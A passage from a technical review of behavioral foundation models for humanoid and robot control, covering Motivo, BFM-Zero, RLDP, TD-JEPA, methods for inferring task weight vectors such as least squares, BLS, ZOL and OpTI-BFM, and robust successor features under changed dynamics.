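| Trained separately for each task | 249.7 | 98% | 94% |
| Planner with the true simulator | 178.5 | 73% | – |
| Motivo, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | 66% | 84% |
| Motivo, 25 million parameters | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
| ASE, an earlier method that also used motion capture | 105.7 | 22% | 40% |
| FB without motion capture | 24.5 | 0% | 0% |

On the reward tasks, the smaller Motivo model averaged 61% of TD3's performance, and the larger one 72%. Given a new reward, the smaller model took about 12 seconds to label sample states with it, infer the code and run a ten-second episode, whereas the planner took at least 30 minutes for one episode.

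The averages hide large differences between tasks. The smaller model earned 88% of TD3's return when the reward was for moving backward at a moderate speed, but only 3% and 1% on two tasks that required it to rotate its body quickly. Of the 50 poses, it always reached 12, including a T-pose and a crouch, and essentially never reached 16 others, most of which involved sitting, lying or supporting the body with the hands. TD3 reached 15 of those 16 about two-thirds of the time or more, so the body was capable of them. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that Motivo performs poorly on tasks far from its motion-capture data, such as movements on the ground.

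This pattern is more informative than the 61% for someone who wants to steer the agent. A new code may work very well or fail completely, depending heavily on whether people in the clips did something similar.

The researchers also tested nine combined goals, each a weighted average of a reward for walking forward and a reward for holding the arms at certain heights. Motivo's return was 74% of TD3's, ranging from 59% when one arm had to be high and the other low to 87% when both had to be high. Motivo had never trained on these combinations as tasks, so the results are direct evidence that an agent of this size can combine goals.

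However, to combine goals, a person has to specify the combined reward and infer a new code from it, because the new code is not simply a weighted average of the old ones. Motivo infers a code by averaging r · B over 100,000 sampled states, with an extra weight of exp(10r) on each. Because of this extra weight, a state with a reward of 1 counts about 300 times as much as a state with a reward of 0.5, instead of twice as much. The researchers found that this method worked better than ordinary regression.

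### When a lower reward looks better

Tirinzoni and colleagues also showed videos of Motivo and TD3 to 50 people, who judged whether each agent had done a task described in a few words or shown in a picture. On the reward tasks, the two agents had similar success rates, although TD3 collected much more reward. Some of the reward Motivo missed was evidently for things viewers did not count as part of the task. Viewers found Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%.

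Motion capture data can also shape behaviour that the reward doesn't specify. One task rewarded the agent whenever its horizontal speed exceeded about 1.4 metres per second, without specifying a direction or posture. Motivo ran forward like a person, probably because most of the running clips show people running forward, whereas TD3 moved unnaturally.

This is some of the best evidence in this field that an agent can do what a person meant when the reward is incomplete. But the information missing from the reward comes from the clips, not the weights. It helps when the person wants ordinary human movement and may interfere otherwise. Natural movement can also be misleading, since viewers sometimes rated Motivo as human-like on tasks they thought it had failed.

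### A physical robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. The behaviour data consisted of 40 motion-capture recordings, each several minutes long. The researchers trained the robot entirely in simulation, varying its mass, friction and sensor noise so that it would cope with real-world differences.

The robot's sensors provide 64 numbers at each step, while the simulator's full description of its state has 463. Li and colleagues therefore gave the policy a history of recent observations and actions, and gave the full state only to the networks that evaluate the policy during training. They also penalised unsafe movements, such as pushing a joint to its limit. This penalty applies to the policy for every code, so it remains when the goal changes. Avoiding unsafe movements is still only a learned tendency,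 because the policy can learn to make them if the other terms in its objective outweigh the penalty.

The next table compares this robot controller with an idealised version that always received the full state and was trained and run without random variations. Lower is better for the tracking and pose errors.

| Version and test | Return on rewards | Tracking error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
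| Idealised version | 299.3 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Robot controller, training simulator | 221.9 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Robot controller, different simulator | 207.3 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Robot controller, different simulator, unfamiliar motions and poses | – | 1.03 | 1.47 |

Making the controller suitable for a real robot barely affected tracking but reduced its return on rewards by 26%. Li and colleagues attribute part of this drop to rewards that are zero unless the robot does almost exactly the right thing, and suspect that the random variations also make it harder to infer the code. The comparison changes both the sensors and the environment, so the contribution of each is unknown. Li and colleagues also did not train a separate agent for each reward, so it is unclear how far the controller is from optimal.

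The agent infers z from a random sample of states, so repeating the inference can produce a different policy even when the reward and the trained networks stay the same. The results were fairly consistent for a reward for moving at a set speed, but a few of the policies inferred for standing still did very badly. In the experiments on the physical robot, the researchers present this variation as an advantage, because one reward for raising an arm produced several ways of doing it. An operator who needs predictable behaviour would have to test a value of z before using it and then keep that value.

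On the real robot, a single trained model handled all three kinds of instruction without further training:

- It followed recorded motions, including walking, dancing and fighting moves, and some taken from ordinary videos.
- It moved between target poses, and settled close to one that was physically impossible.
- It followed rewards for speed, turning, wrist height and pelvis height, and for combinations such as moving backward with its arms raised.

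The robot also recovered from pushes and kicks, and got up after someone pulled it to the ground. These demonstrations show that the method works outside simulation. However, they covered a few selected tasks, and the researchers describe them as qualitative, so they do not show how often the robot fails to follow a new instruction.

In two harder tasks, the robot performed better after a search for new codes. The first task was to stand on one leg with a 4 kg weight attached to its torso. With the original code, the robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. Testing candidate codes in the simulator produced one that kept it balanced for more than 15 seconds. The second task was to leap under changed friction, and a search over a sequence of codes reduced the tracking error by about 29%.

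Neither search changed the networks, so the trained model could already produce the better behaviour, and the original inference had failed to find it. This is encouraging because searching over codes is much easier than retraining, but the search required a simulator and a way to score each attempt, so it involved more than changing the weights.

### Later humanoid models

Several models from autumn 2026 extend this approach. *P-BFM* adds perception so that the robot can adapt its movements to the terrain, and reports tests in simulation and the real world. The variety of motions and terrains in its training still limits how far its behaviour generalizes. *I-BFM* includes objects in the training environment, and a person can use rewards to make the humanoid carry, push or kick them without further policy training. Motivo could not do this because it sensed only its own body. *CrossBFM* uses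 one shared space of codes for humanoids with different bodies.

*BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines long-term forecasts with a model of the immediate dynamics, which adjusts the robot's actions as it moves. This brings back some planning, much as adding a learned model to GPI did in earlier work.

### Testing a simpler way to learn features

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi et al., 2026) tests whether an agent needs to learn its features together with the forecasts for its policies, as FB does. The method, RLDP, first trains an encoder φ to predict its own features for the next few states, given the agent's actions. It then freezes the features and learns successor features and policies for them. The first stage involves no policies or long-term values, so errors in them cannot distort the features.

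Prediction alone led to a mild form of representation collapse, in which the features of different states became more similar as training went on. This narrows the range of rewards that the features can express, so RLDP adds a penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ ‖E[φφᵀ] − I‖²

The penalty is zero when the features are uncorrelated and equally large on average. Even a small weight of λ = 0.01 prevented the features from becoming more alike and significantly improved returns.

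The researchers compared RLDP with FB and with PSM, another method based on successor measures, using 512 features for each. They also tested features from an untrained network. The table shows average scores over four tasks for each body, with a maximum of 1,000 per task.

| Body | Untrained features | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
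| Four-legged robot | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point in a maze | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| Average | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

The three trained methods score almost the same overall, which supports the claim that simple prediction can be enough. The choice of method still matters for particular tasks. For example, FB scored 977 at making the walker flip, while RLDP scored 493.

Jajoo and colleagues also tested RLDP on Motivo's 45 reward tasks, using the same motion-capture regularization to train the policies. RLDP, which uses simpler features, was competitive with the other methods. But on crawling and rotating, the hardest tasks for Motivo, all of these methods did poorly compared with an agent that learned its features and policies online.

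The paper also bounds how far the policy can fall short of the best one. Let L be RLDP's loss, r_max the largest reward, and C a measure of how differently the two policies use the states and actions in the data. If the policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, its return falls short by at most

C · r_max/(1 − γ)² × √(L/(1 − √(L/λ))).

With γ = 0.98 and C, r_max and λ all equal to 1, a loss of only 0.0001 gives a bound of about 25, half of the largest possible return. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² makes this bound grow faster with the horizon than the earlier ones. The bound also assumes that the features can express the reward and the values exactly, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

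### TD-JEPA and learning from images

RLDP predicts a few steps ahead. TD-JEPA, another method from Meta, predicts the long-term consequences of each policy. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, use two encoders, φ for the input to the policy and ψ for the features that define rewards. A robot in a building might need its joint angles for the first and the layout of the building for the second. The main network, T, learns from single steps of experience:

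T(φ(s), a, z) ≈ ψ(s′) + γ T(φ(s′), a′, z)

This is the Bellman equation for successor features, except that the agent learns the features at the same time. The researchers prove that the features cannot collapse in a simplified version of the method where T is always optimal for the current encoders. Their proof that the method approximates the successor measure well also assumes that transitions are equally likely in both directions, which is false for a moving body. In practice, they add a penalty that keeps the features different from each other.

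TD-JEPA and seven other methods were tested on 65 tasks in 13 environments, with both direct state measurements and images as input. All the methods used the same architecture and had comparable tuning. In the next table, the first two rows give scores out of 1,000, and the others give the percentage of goals reached.

| Tasks and input | Laplacian | HILP | FB | RLDP | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
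| Control Suite, states | 591 | 620 | 648 | 610 | 661 |
| Control Suite, images | 293 | 391 | 456 | 526 | 629 |
| Mazes and object handling, states | 15% | 38% | 39% | 27% | 38% |
| Mazes and object handling, images | 31% | 33% | 40% | 39% | 41% |

TD-JEPA's clearest gain is on Control Suite tasks learned from images, where it scored only 5% lower than when learning from states, compared with 30% lower for FB. In the other three rows, TD-JEPA is roughly level with the best methods. BYOL-γ, one of the methods not in the table, predicts the long-term behaviour of the policy that collected the data. It matched TD-JEPA on mazes and objects from images but did worse on the same tasks from states.

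RLDP's advantage on data covering few behaviours may not extend beyond locomotion. Jajoo and colleagues found it particularly robust on such data, where it beat every method they compared it with on five of six tasks. But in Bagatella and colleagues' maze and object tests, which also used low-coverage data, RLDP reached only 27% of goals from states, compared with 39% for FB.

Object handling remained difficult, even though a person could easily specify the goals. When the agent had to move two cubes, no method succeeded more than 3% of the time with image observations. With state observations, HILP succeeded 20% of the time and TD-JEPA about 4%.

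Implementation and tuning can affect results as much as the choice of method. With a separate state encoder and careful tuning, Bagatella and colleagues obtained scores from images 1.3 times as high as those previously reported for HILP, and 2.4 times as high for RLDP.

### Does a larger agent become more reliable?

The best evidence that the method fails less often as the agent grows, and does not just run on large agents, comes from the two sizes of Motivo. Going from 25 million to 288 million parameters raised the share of poses reached from 48% to 66% and the average return on rewards by 19%, but the share of new motions followed rose only from 83% to 84%. The larger model also had a different architecture, with connections that make very deep networks easier to train, so its size may not be the only cause. The averages also do not show how many of the smaller model's failures on rewards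 and poses persist in the larger one.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also ran a more systematic test with three model sizes and five amounts of motion capture data, from about two hours to the full 29. Larger models benefited more from additional data. The test focused on how well the agent reproduced motions, which is easier for a model trained to imitate than pursuing an unfamiliar reward.

Performance rose as the code grew from 32 numbers to between 128 and 256, but fell at 512 because the features learned by B collapsed. The researchers suspect that a code of 512 numbers would need a larger forward network and more data in each update. With 32 or 64 numbers, the agent never learned some of the hardest behaviours, such as cartwheels and backflips.

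More varied data can make value estimates more reliable. In a small maze, Jeen found that FB's estimated values rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, even though the resulting policies performed badly. Jeen's correction for this overestimation, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, helped more as the dataset shrank.

Incomplete observations cause two problems. When Jeen added noise to what a simulated walker could observe, the agent misidentified the task if the noise affected the input to B, and misjudged its own state if the noise affected the input to F and the policy. Jeen's remedy is to give the networks a memory of recent observations and actions, which helps only if those observations contain the missing information. Li and colleagues gave their robot's policy the same kind of memory.

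Pretraining can also make later learning faster, but the evidence is mixed. Bagatella and colleagues found that continuing from a pretrained agent required much less data than starting from scratch, and that the image encoder often needed no further training. Jeen pretrained agents on a small, poor dataset and then trained them on a much better one, but after 250,000 updates they did no better than agents trained from scratch. The poor pretraining data in Jeen's experiment may explain the difference.

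*Humanoid-GPT* (2026) tests scale over a wider range with another kind of humanoid controller, a network trained to copy motions without successor features. Its performance on new motions kept improving as the dataset grew from 2 million to 2 billion tokens, although the gains began to shrink towards the top of the range. Li and colleagues note that nobody has worked out comparable scaling laws for models like theirs. A suitable study would count how often new rewards lead to unacceptable behaviour at each model size, and infer each code several times.

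The closest published method for language-model agents appears to be *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), which uses a language model to predict an action's consequences in words. It does not use numerical successor features or GPI.

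## Turning a new goal into a weight vector

In the two hardest tests of the physical humanoid, the trained model already contained a better policy than the one the robot first ran. The weak point was task inference, which turns a reward into a weight vector w. Errors there can make a well-trained agent pursue the wrong goal.

### Fitting the weights by least squares

The usual method is linear regression. It takes a sample of states, the features φᵢ of each state and the reward rᵢ that the new goal gives it. It returns the weights that make the average squared difference between φᵢ · w and rᵢ as small as possible:

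w = (Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φᵢrᵢ

The second sum adds up the features of the sampled states, each multiplied by its reward. The inverse matrix corrects for features that overlap or differ in scale. If the features are uncorrelated and equally large, the matrix changes only the length of w, and the formula amounts to the average of r · B that forward-backward (FB) agents use. The agent then uses the resulting d numbers in GPI or to select a single policy.

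The calculation is fast, but it needs many reward labels. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella et al., 2025) follows standard practice in using 50,000 labels for its reference agent. In a simulator, a formula can supply the labels. For a robot that sees only images, someone may have to judge each image, and a single image often doesn't show whether the robot has succeeded.

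If the reward lies in the span of the features and the sample is varied enough, the fit is exact. Otherwise the fit is approximate and tends to be closer for the kinds of state that are most common in the sample.

Suppose a household robot has two features and 100 labelled states. Its goal is to be at the charger, and being in the kitchen also has some value.

| Place | Labelled states | Features | True reward | Estimate with least squares, w ≈ (0.02, 0.25) | Estimate with w = (0.6, 0.8) |
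|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 80 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | 18 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Charger | 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

The least-squares estimates are off by only 0.04 on average, but they rank the kitchen above the charger, so a robot that can stay in any location will stay in the kitchen and earn 0.2 per step instead of 1. The weights (0.6, 0.8) have an average squared error about 23 times as large, yet they send the robot to the charger.

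The mix of states causes the mistake. With equal numbers of labelled states from the three places, least squares would give the weights (0.4, 0.4) and rank the charger first. Motivo's inference counteracts this kind of imbalance by giving extra weight to states with high rewards.

Asadulaev and colleagues demonstrate a similar failure with a trained FB agent. Its environment is a flat ring, and most of its data comes from near the inner edge. They gave it rewards shaped like a square, a cross and two circles. Standard inference blurred all three shapes because it mainly fitted the densely sampled area. A different weight vector for the same trained features reproduced the shapes much more sharply, so the blurring came from the inference method rather than the features.

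### A bound that includes where the agent goes

The example shows that large reward errors can be harmless and small ones costly. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a bound that allows for this. Let r be the true reward, r̂ = φ · w the estimated one, and π and π̂ the policies that are optimal for each. Then

loss of π̂ under r ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞.

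Here ‖Δr‖∞ is the largest error in the estimated reward of any state. ‖ΔM‖₁ measures how differently the two policies behave. For each starting state, it sums the absolute differences between the policies' expected discounted visits to every state, then takes the largest sum.

The proof starts from the loss, which equals the difference in visits multiplied by the true reward. Replacing the true reward with the estimated reward minus its error splits this into two parts. The part with the estimated reward is at most zero, because π̂ is optimal for that reward. The part with the reward error is at most the product in the bound.

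In the example, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the robot can reach any place in one step. The least-squares policy makes 10 discounted visits to the kitchen, while the optimal policy makes 10 to the charger, so ‖ΔM‖₁ is 20. The largest reward error is about 0.85, so the bound on the loss is about 17. The actual loss is 8. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), the robot goes to the same place as the optimal policy, so ‖ΔM‖₁ and the bound are both zero, even though some reward estimates are off by 0.6.

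Any policy makes 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits in total, so ‖ΔM‖₁ is at most 2/(1 − γ). At that maximum, the new bound gives the same penalty as the 2018 bound for rewards outside the span. The new bound is tighter whenever the two policies visit some of the same states. However, it assumes that the agent's policy is exactly optimal for the estimated reward, and calculating ‖ΔM‖₁ requires already knowing which states the best policy visits.

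### Beyond least squares

Since the difference in visits is unknown, Tu and colleagues use the ranking of rewards as a substitute. Their method, BLS, tries to keep the estimated rewards of good states above those of all other states:

1. Divide the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a set N containing the rest. When rewards are sparse, G contains the states with the maximum reward. When most states give some reward, it contains the top 5%.
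2. Fit w_LS by least squares and use it as the starting point.
3. Adjust w by gradient descent to reduce the loss

   log Σ_G exp(−φ · w) + log Σ_N exp(φ · w) + λ × average of (φ · w − φ · w_LS)².

4. After each adjustment, rescale w to length 1. Stop after 500 steps and run the policy for the final w.

The first term mainly raises the lowest estimates in G, and the second mainly lowers the highest estimates in N. The third keeps the estimated rewards close to the least-squares fit, and λ determines how strongly. Common states affect the first two terms much less than they affect least squares. For instance, duplicating every state in N adds a constant to the loss and leaves the best w unchanged. In the household example, minimising only the first two terms over vectors of length 1 gives weights of about (0.6, 0.8).

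The optimisation requires no new interaction with the environment, and took less than a second on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated mazes and object-handling tasks, and 1.4 seconds for a humanoid. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they have observed the link between reward rankings and visits empirically but have not proved it. The bound motivates BLS but does not guarantee that BLS will improve on least squares.

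The method was tested on nine OGBench domains with five kinds of learned features. Four appeared in earlier comparisons, and the fifth, ICVF, also learns from data without rewards. The table gives average success rates over three random seeds.

| Features | States, least squares | States, BLS | Images, least squares | Images, BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
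| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| FB | 40.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% | 35.7% | 39.8% |

With HILP features and state inputs, BLS roughly matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals, which averaged 37.7%. The largest gains from BLS came on tasks where least squares had mostly failed. With HILP, for example, success at moving two cubes rose from 2.8% to 25.6%. BLS also made some results worse. With ICVF, success at moving a single cube fell from 19.5% to 13.3%.

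A small λ works better for sparse rewards and a large λ for dense ones. On OGBench, the researchers used values from 0.3 to 20, depending on the features and the type of input. Someone applying BLS to a new agent would also have to choose λ, and might not get the same gains.

On some image-based tasks, no choice of weights helped. In one ant maze, neither method succeeded more than 0.1% of the time with any of the five kinds of features, although FB succeeded about half the time with state inputs. Moving two cubes from images was also nearly impossible. Perhaps the networks contained no suitable policy, or both methods failed to find it. Either way, a better regression would not have let a person steer these agents to the goal.

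BLS had less room for improvement with dense rewards, but it still raised the average return on 18 of 20 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. It also improved 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, with the largest gains on crawling and raising the arms. The researchers repeated the humanoid test on five separately trained networks of the same design as Motivo. Relative to agents trained for each task, the average return was 0.50 with least squares, 0.61 with Motivo's own weighting, and 0.70 when BLS started from that weighting. The choice of inference method alone therefore changed the average return by about 40%.

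### More features, worse behaviour

When the features cannot express a reward, an obvious response is to learn more features. Tu and colleagues tried this with HILP in one medium-sized maze, keeping the number of reward labels the same.

| Features | Success, least squares | Success, BLS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9% | 84.7% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| 200 | 25.3% | 82.1% |
| 500 | 9.2% | 79.6% |
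| 1,000 | 22.0% | 82.7% |

With 500 features, least squares nearly always failed, yet the policy BLS found in the same networks usually succeeded. The agent could therefore still reach the goal, but the extra features had made it much harder for least squares to find the right policy. This differs from Motivo's decline at 512 features, which its developers attributed to collapsed features. The experiment covers one maze and one kind of feature, and with 1,000 features the BLS results varied widely between seeds. Still, it shows that a designer cannot assume a richer set of features will make an agent easier to steer.

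Another approach is to make the features depend on the task. In *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) divide w into blocks. The agent computes the first block in the usual way, which roughly locates the rewards, then uses it to select more detailed features for the next block. For example, if the first block places the reward in the top left corner of a room, the later features can distinguish places within that corner.

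With only two blocks, this scheme can in theory represent any mapping from rewards to weights, including non-linear ones. Gains in practice were moderate. On a simulated arm that had to reach precise positions, success rose by a relative 15%. Cetin and colleagues suggest that the range of tasks a model can express was not the main limitation in their test environments, which agrees with what BLS later found in the maze.

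### Learning the weights by acting

An agent that can try out its policies can correct a poor fit using the rewards it receives. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Both start with the least-squares weights, change only the vector that selects the policy, and keep the policy network fixed.

The first method, ReLA, splits the action value into two parts:

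Q = ψ · w + (the value of the reward that φ · w leaves out).

The trained agent already estimates the first part. ReLA trains a small network to estimate the second part from new episodes, then moves the policy vector in the direction that increases their sum.

The second method, LoLA, tries several vectors close to the current one. It runs each from the same state for 100 or 250 steps, then moves the current vector towards those that led to more reward. It has to reset the environment to that state before each run, which largely limits it to simulation.

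After 20 episodes, LoLA had improved returns by about 10% in the Control Suite and 40% on the humanoid. It was the only method tested that improved steadily everywhere. ReLA's performance sometimes dropped before improving, especially in the point-mass maze. Retraining all of the humanoid's policy parameters worked far worse, because the agent lost its skills within a few steps and did not recover quickly.

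Sikchi and colleagues also ran longer searches to find out why the original policies underperformed. Searches that used the true reward consistently found better policies than searches that used the estimated reward φ · w. This is direct evidence that the fit discards information the agent could have used.

On OGBench, however, 20 episodes of interaction did more harm than good. Tu and colleagues measured average success rates of 28.7% with least squares, 27.7% with LoLA, 20.8% with ReLA and 35.1% with BLS. The rewards there are sparse, so an agent that seldom reaches the goal has little to learn from in so few episodes.

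*Optimistic Task Inference* addresses a different problem, the cost of labels. Its method, OpTI-BFM, starts with no labelled states and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate w by least squares from the rewards received so far, together with a region of weight vectors that those rewards do not rule out.
2. Score each candidate policy by the highest return it would have under any weights in that region.
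3. Take one action with the policy that scores highest.
4. Observe the reward and shrink the region.

If one policy has an estimated return of 5 ± 1 and another has 4 ± 3, the agent tries the second because its return could be as high as 7, compared with 6 for the first. The agent then either gets a high return or learns that its estimate was too high.

Rupf and colleagues prove that the total loss over n episodes grows no faster than about d√n, so the bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof covers a slower version that chooses a policy once per episode. It also assumes perfect successor features and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, plus random noise. In experiments with a simulated walker, cheetah and four-legged robot, the method matched the 50,000-label fit within five episodes, or about 5,000 steps. By giving old rewards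 less weight, it could also follow a target speed that changed over time.

The method needs fewer labels, but it still estimates w by least squares, so it does not remove the errors caused by missing features. While learning, the agent acts on the most favourable guess about its goal. This is acceptable in a simulator, but an operator might not want a heavy robot to test its guesses near people.

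### Estimating a policy's visits from old data

Asadulaev and colleagues avoid new interaction by using the trained FB networks to predict where each policy would go. Their method, ZOL, estimates how much more often the policy for z visits a state–action pair than the dataset does:

ratio(s, a) ≈ (1 − γ) × (average of F over the starting states) · B(s, a).

A ratio of 3 means that the policy visits the pair three times as often, so the pair's reward label should count three times. Averaging the labels, weighted by these ratios, estimates the policy's return. ZOL then searches for the z with the highest estimate, while penalising extreme ratios and vectors far from the original one.

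Across 16 control tasks, ZOL raised FB's average return from 593 to 627. On OGBench, Tu and colleagues found that ZOL and least squares had similar averages (40.2% and 40.8%) but differed greatly on individual tasks. In a scene with several objects to manipulate, ZOL succeeded 33.5% of the time and least squares 7.6%. ZOL works only with FB-type representations, and it cannot evaluate a goal that requires the agent to spend long periods in situations missing from its data.

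The methods differ mainly in what they require beyond the trained agent.

| Method | Reward labels for stored states | New episodes with rewards | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Yes | No | None |
| BLS | Yes | No | A reward threshold and λ |
| ZOL | Yes | No | FB networks and starting states |
| OpTI-BFM | No | About 5 in tests | Freedom to explore |
| ReLA | Yes, for the first fit | Tens | Training a small extra network |
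| LoLA | Yes, for the first fit | Tens | Resets to earlier states |

### Goals without a reward formula

A person can also specify a goal by showing the agent what to do. For a target pose g, Tirinzoni and colleagues use B(g) as the weight vector, with no regression. Tu and colleagues found that an agent using this method reached 50% of target poses, compared with 14% when they rewarded closeness to the pose and fitted the weights by least squares. For a motion, the agent averages B over the next few frames and updates the vector at every step.

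The weight vector w can also be learned from preferences. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) start with pairs of short recordings in which the better one is labelled, and search for a w that gives the preferred recording a higher average reward. For fixed features this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Fitting a separate reward model first worked much worse because its predictions bunched together in the middle of the range.

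With 2,000 comparisons, the search alone gave an average return of 533 on four walker tasks. Adjusting the networks as well raised it to 763, but this requires retraining beyond changing the weight vector. In these tests, a program generated the preferences from the true reward. Yang and colleagues also used the adjusted networks with human preferences for three robot manipulation datasets.

*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) handles instructions in words by using a video model to generate a clip of the requested behaviour. It then matches each frame to the most similar observation in the agent's data and computes a vector that makes the agent imitate those states. A person can watch the clip to check whether it matches the instruction, although the agent may still fail to reproduce it.

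### A good fit to the wrong reward

All of these methods fit w to the labels, preferences or examples that people supply, so they cannot detect when this data fails to express what the person wanted. Suppose the labels for the household robot give a reward of 1 for standing next to the charger, whether or not the robot is plugged in. With suitable features, w can fit these labels perfectly, but the robot will stand beside the charger until its battery runs out.

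According to *RLZero*, one reason such mistakes are common even among experts is that people often cannot predict which behaviour will maximise a reward they have written. A person is unlikely to find the mistake by examining the learned weights, but may find it by comparing the estimated rewards of a few important states, including rare and dangerous ones.

The fit can also drop a part of the reward that the person specified correctly. Some of Motivo's reward functions penalise forceful movements, a common way to prevent rapid, unnatural motion. But B receives only the body's state, not the motor commands, so this penalty never enters the weight vector. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that they rely entirely on the motion-capture training to prevent such movements. Increasing the penalty would not make the humanoid move more gently.

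## Changed dynamics, non-linear goals and several agents

An agent with the right weights can still perform poorly if its environment has changed since training, if its goal does not break down into rewards for single steps, or if other agents change their behaviour at the same time. Each case violates an assumption behind successor features or GPI, and researchers have found partial solutions for each.

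### When the environment changes

In the 2016 paper, Barreto and colleagues say that separating ψ from w helps whether the dynamics or the reward changes, because the agent has to relearn only the affected part. But a new reward changes only the d numbers in w, while a change in dynamics, such as a slippery floor, can invalidate the successor features of every stored policy. Until the agent relearns them, GPI ranks actions by what they would have achieved in the old environment. The earlier bounds do not apply either, because they assume fixed dynamics.

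*Robust Successor Features* treats dynamics the way successor features treat rewards. It writes the probability of each transition as a weighted sum of known transition features. The weights p are non-negative, add up to 1 and describe the current conditions, such as how slippery the floor is. In place of the list ψ, the agent stores a matrix τ with one row per transition feature and one column per reward feature. The value of an action is then

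Q = pᵀ τ w,

so the agent can respond to new dynamics by changing p, and to a new reward by changing w.

τ also depends on the dynamics under which the agent learned it, so changing p corrects only the first transition. The forecast for later transitions still describes the old environment.

Suppose a robot is two steps from its goal and gets −1 for every attempted step, without discounting. It learned τ on a dry floor, where every step succeeds. The first row of τ gives −2, the value if the first step succeeds. The second gives −3, the value if the first step fails and all later steps succeed. On a new floor where half of all steps fail, p is (0.5, 0.5) and the estimate is −2.5. This is closer than the old −2 to the true value of −4, which is lower because each of the two steps takes two attempts on average.

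Adding a correct forecast to the library doesn't solve the problem. If the robot also has a τ learned on a floor like the new one, that τ gives −4, but GPI keeps the higher estimate of −2.5. The robot would therefore choose the slippery path over a carpeted detour that always takes three steps.

The paper's bound reflects this. Let z and q be the reward and dynamics weights of a stored task, and let κ be a limit on how much the next-state probabilities differ between that task and the new one, summed over all next states. Then

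Q* − Q^π ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max min[ ‖w − z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1 − γ) ] + γ φ_max ‖w‖/(1 − γ)² × max κ + ‖w‖ρ ),

where the minimum and maximum run over the stored tasks and ρ is the largest error in the learned τ. The minimum is small if a single stored task resembles the new one. The maximum is small only if every stored task has similar dynamics, because any of them can supply the estimate that GPI acts on. When κ is zero throughout, the bound reduces to the earlier one for rewards alone.

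The new terms grow quickly with the horizon. Suppose γ = 0.9, φ_max and the lengths of the weight vectors are 1, the reward matches and τ is perfect. If 1% of the probability moves to different next states, κ is 0.02 and the bound is 20 × (0.2 + 1.8) = 40. The largest possible loss is 20, and the bound already reaches that at a shift of 0.5%, so it guarantees nothing for shifts of that size or larger.

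The experiment used a grid of 3 by 4 cells with one blocked cell, one good exit and one bad exit. The agent moved as intended with some probability and otherwise slipped sideways. The full model and a universal successor features approximator (USFA) both trained on four combinations of slipperiness and step cost. Two restricted versions of the full model trained on variation in only one of those two factors. The researchers tested all four models on 620 combinations, almost all new.

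| Method | What varied in training | Average error in values | States with the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | Both | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| USFA | Both | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust, restricted | Dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |
| Robust, restricted | Rewards only | 0.186 | 86.8% |

The USFA was most accurate when the slipperiness was close to the average of its training worlds, which suggests that it had learned a blend of them. The robust agent also had more information, because the researchers gave it the true dynamics weights and the USFA had no input for them. The agent makes a choice in only nine of the grid's cells, so the difference between 93.6% and 86.7% is less than one cell.

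In another test, the agents had to estimate the weights themselves, and the robust agent adapted within 50 steps in all the new worlds. But the researchers supplied the features, and they acknowledge that linear dynamics may not hold in complex settings such as robot control.

### Recognising new dynamics from experience

Forward-backward (FB) agents also blend the dynamics of different environments. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained an FB agent on random movements through grids with doors in different places. The best route from a given cell to the goal depended on which door was open. FB averaged future state visits over all the layouts, so its policy was suboptimal in every layout, including those in its training data.

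The proposed fix adds a network that takes a short trajectory from the current environment, without rewards, and summarises the dynamics as a vector h. Only the forward network F receives h as an extra input, because giving h to the backward network B made the value estimates too smooth. A refined version also draws the policy codes for each environment from a cone around its h, to keep policies for different environments from using the same codes.

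With these changes, returns were up to twice those of the baselines, and the gains extended to new variants of the environments. The tests covered grids and a point-mass maze, each with 30 training variants and 20 new ones, and a simulated ant in wind, with 16 training variants and 4 new ones. The agent still has to explore a new environment briefly to recognise it, which may be risky for a robot that has not yet adapted to the conditions.

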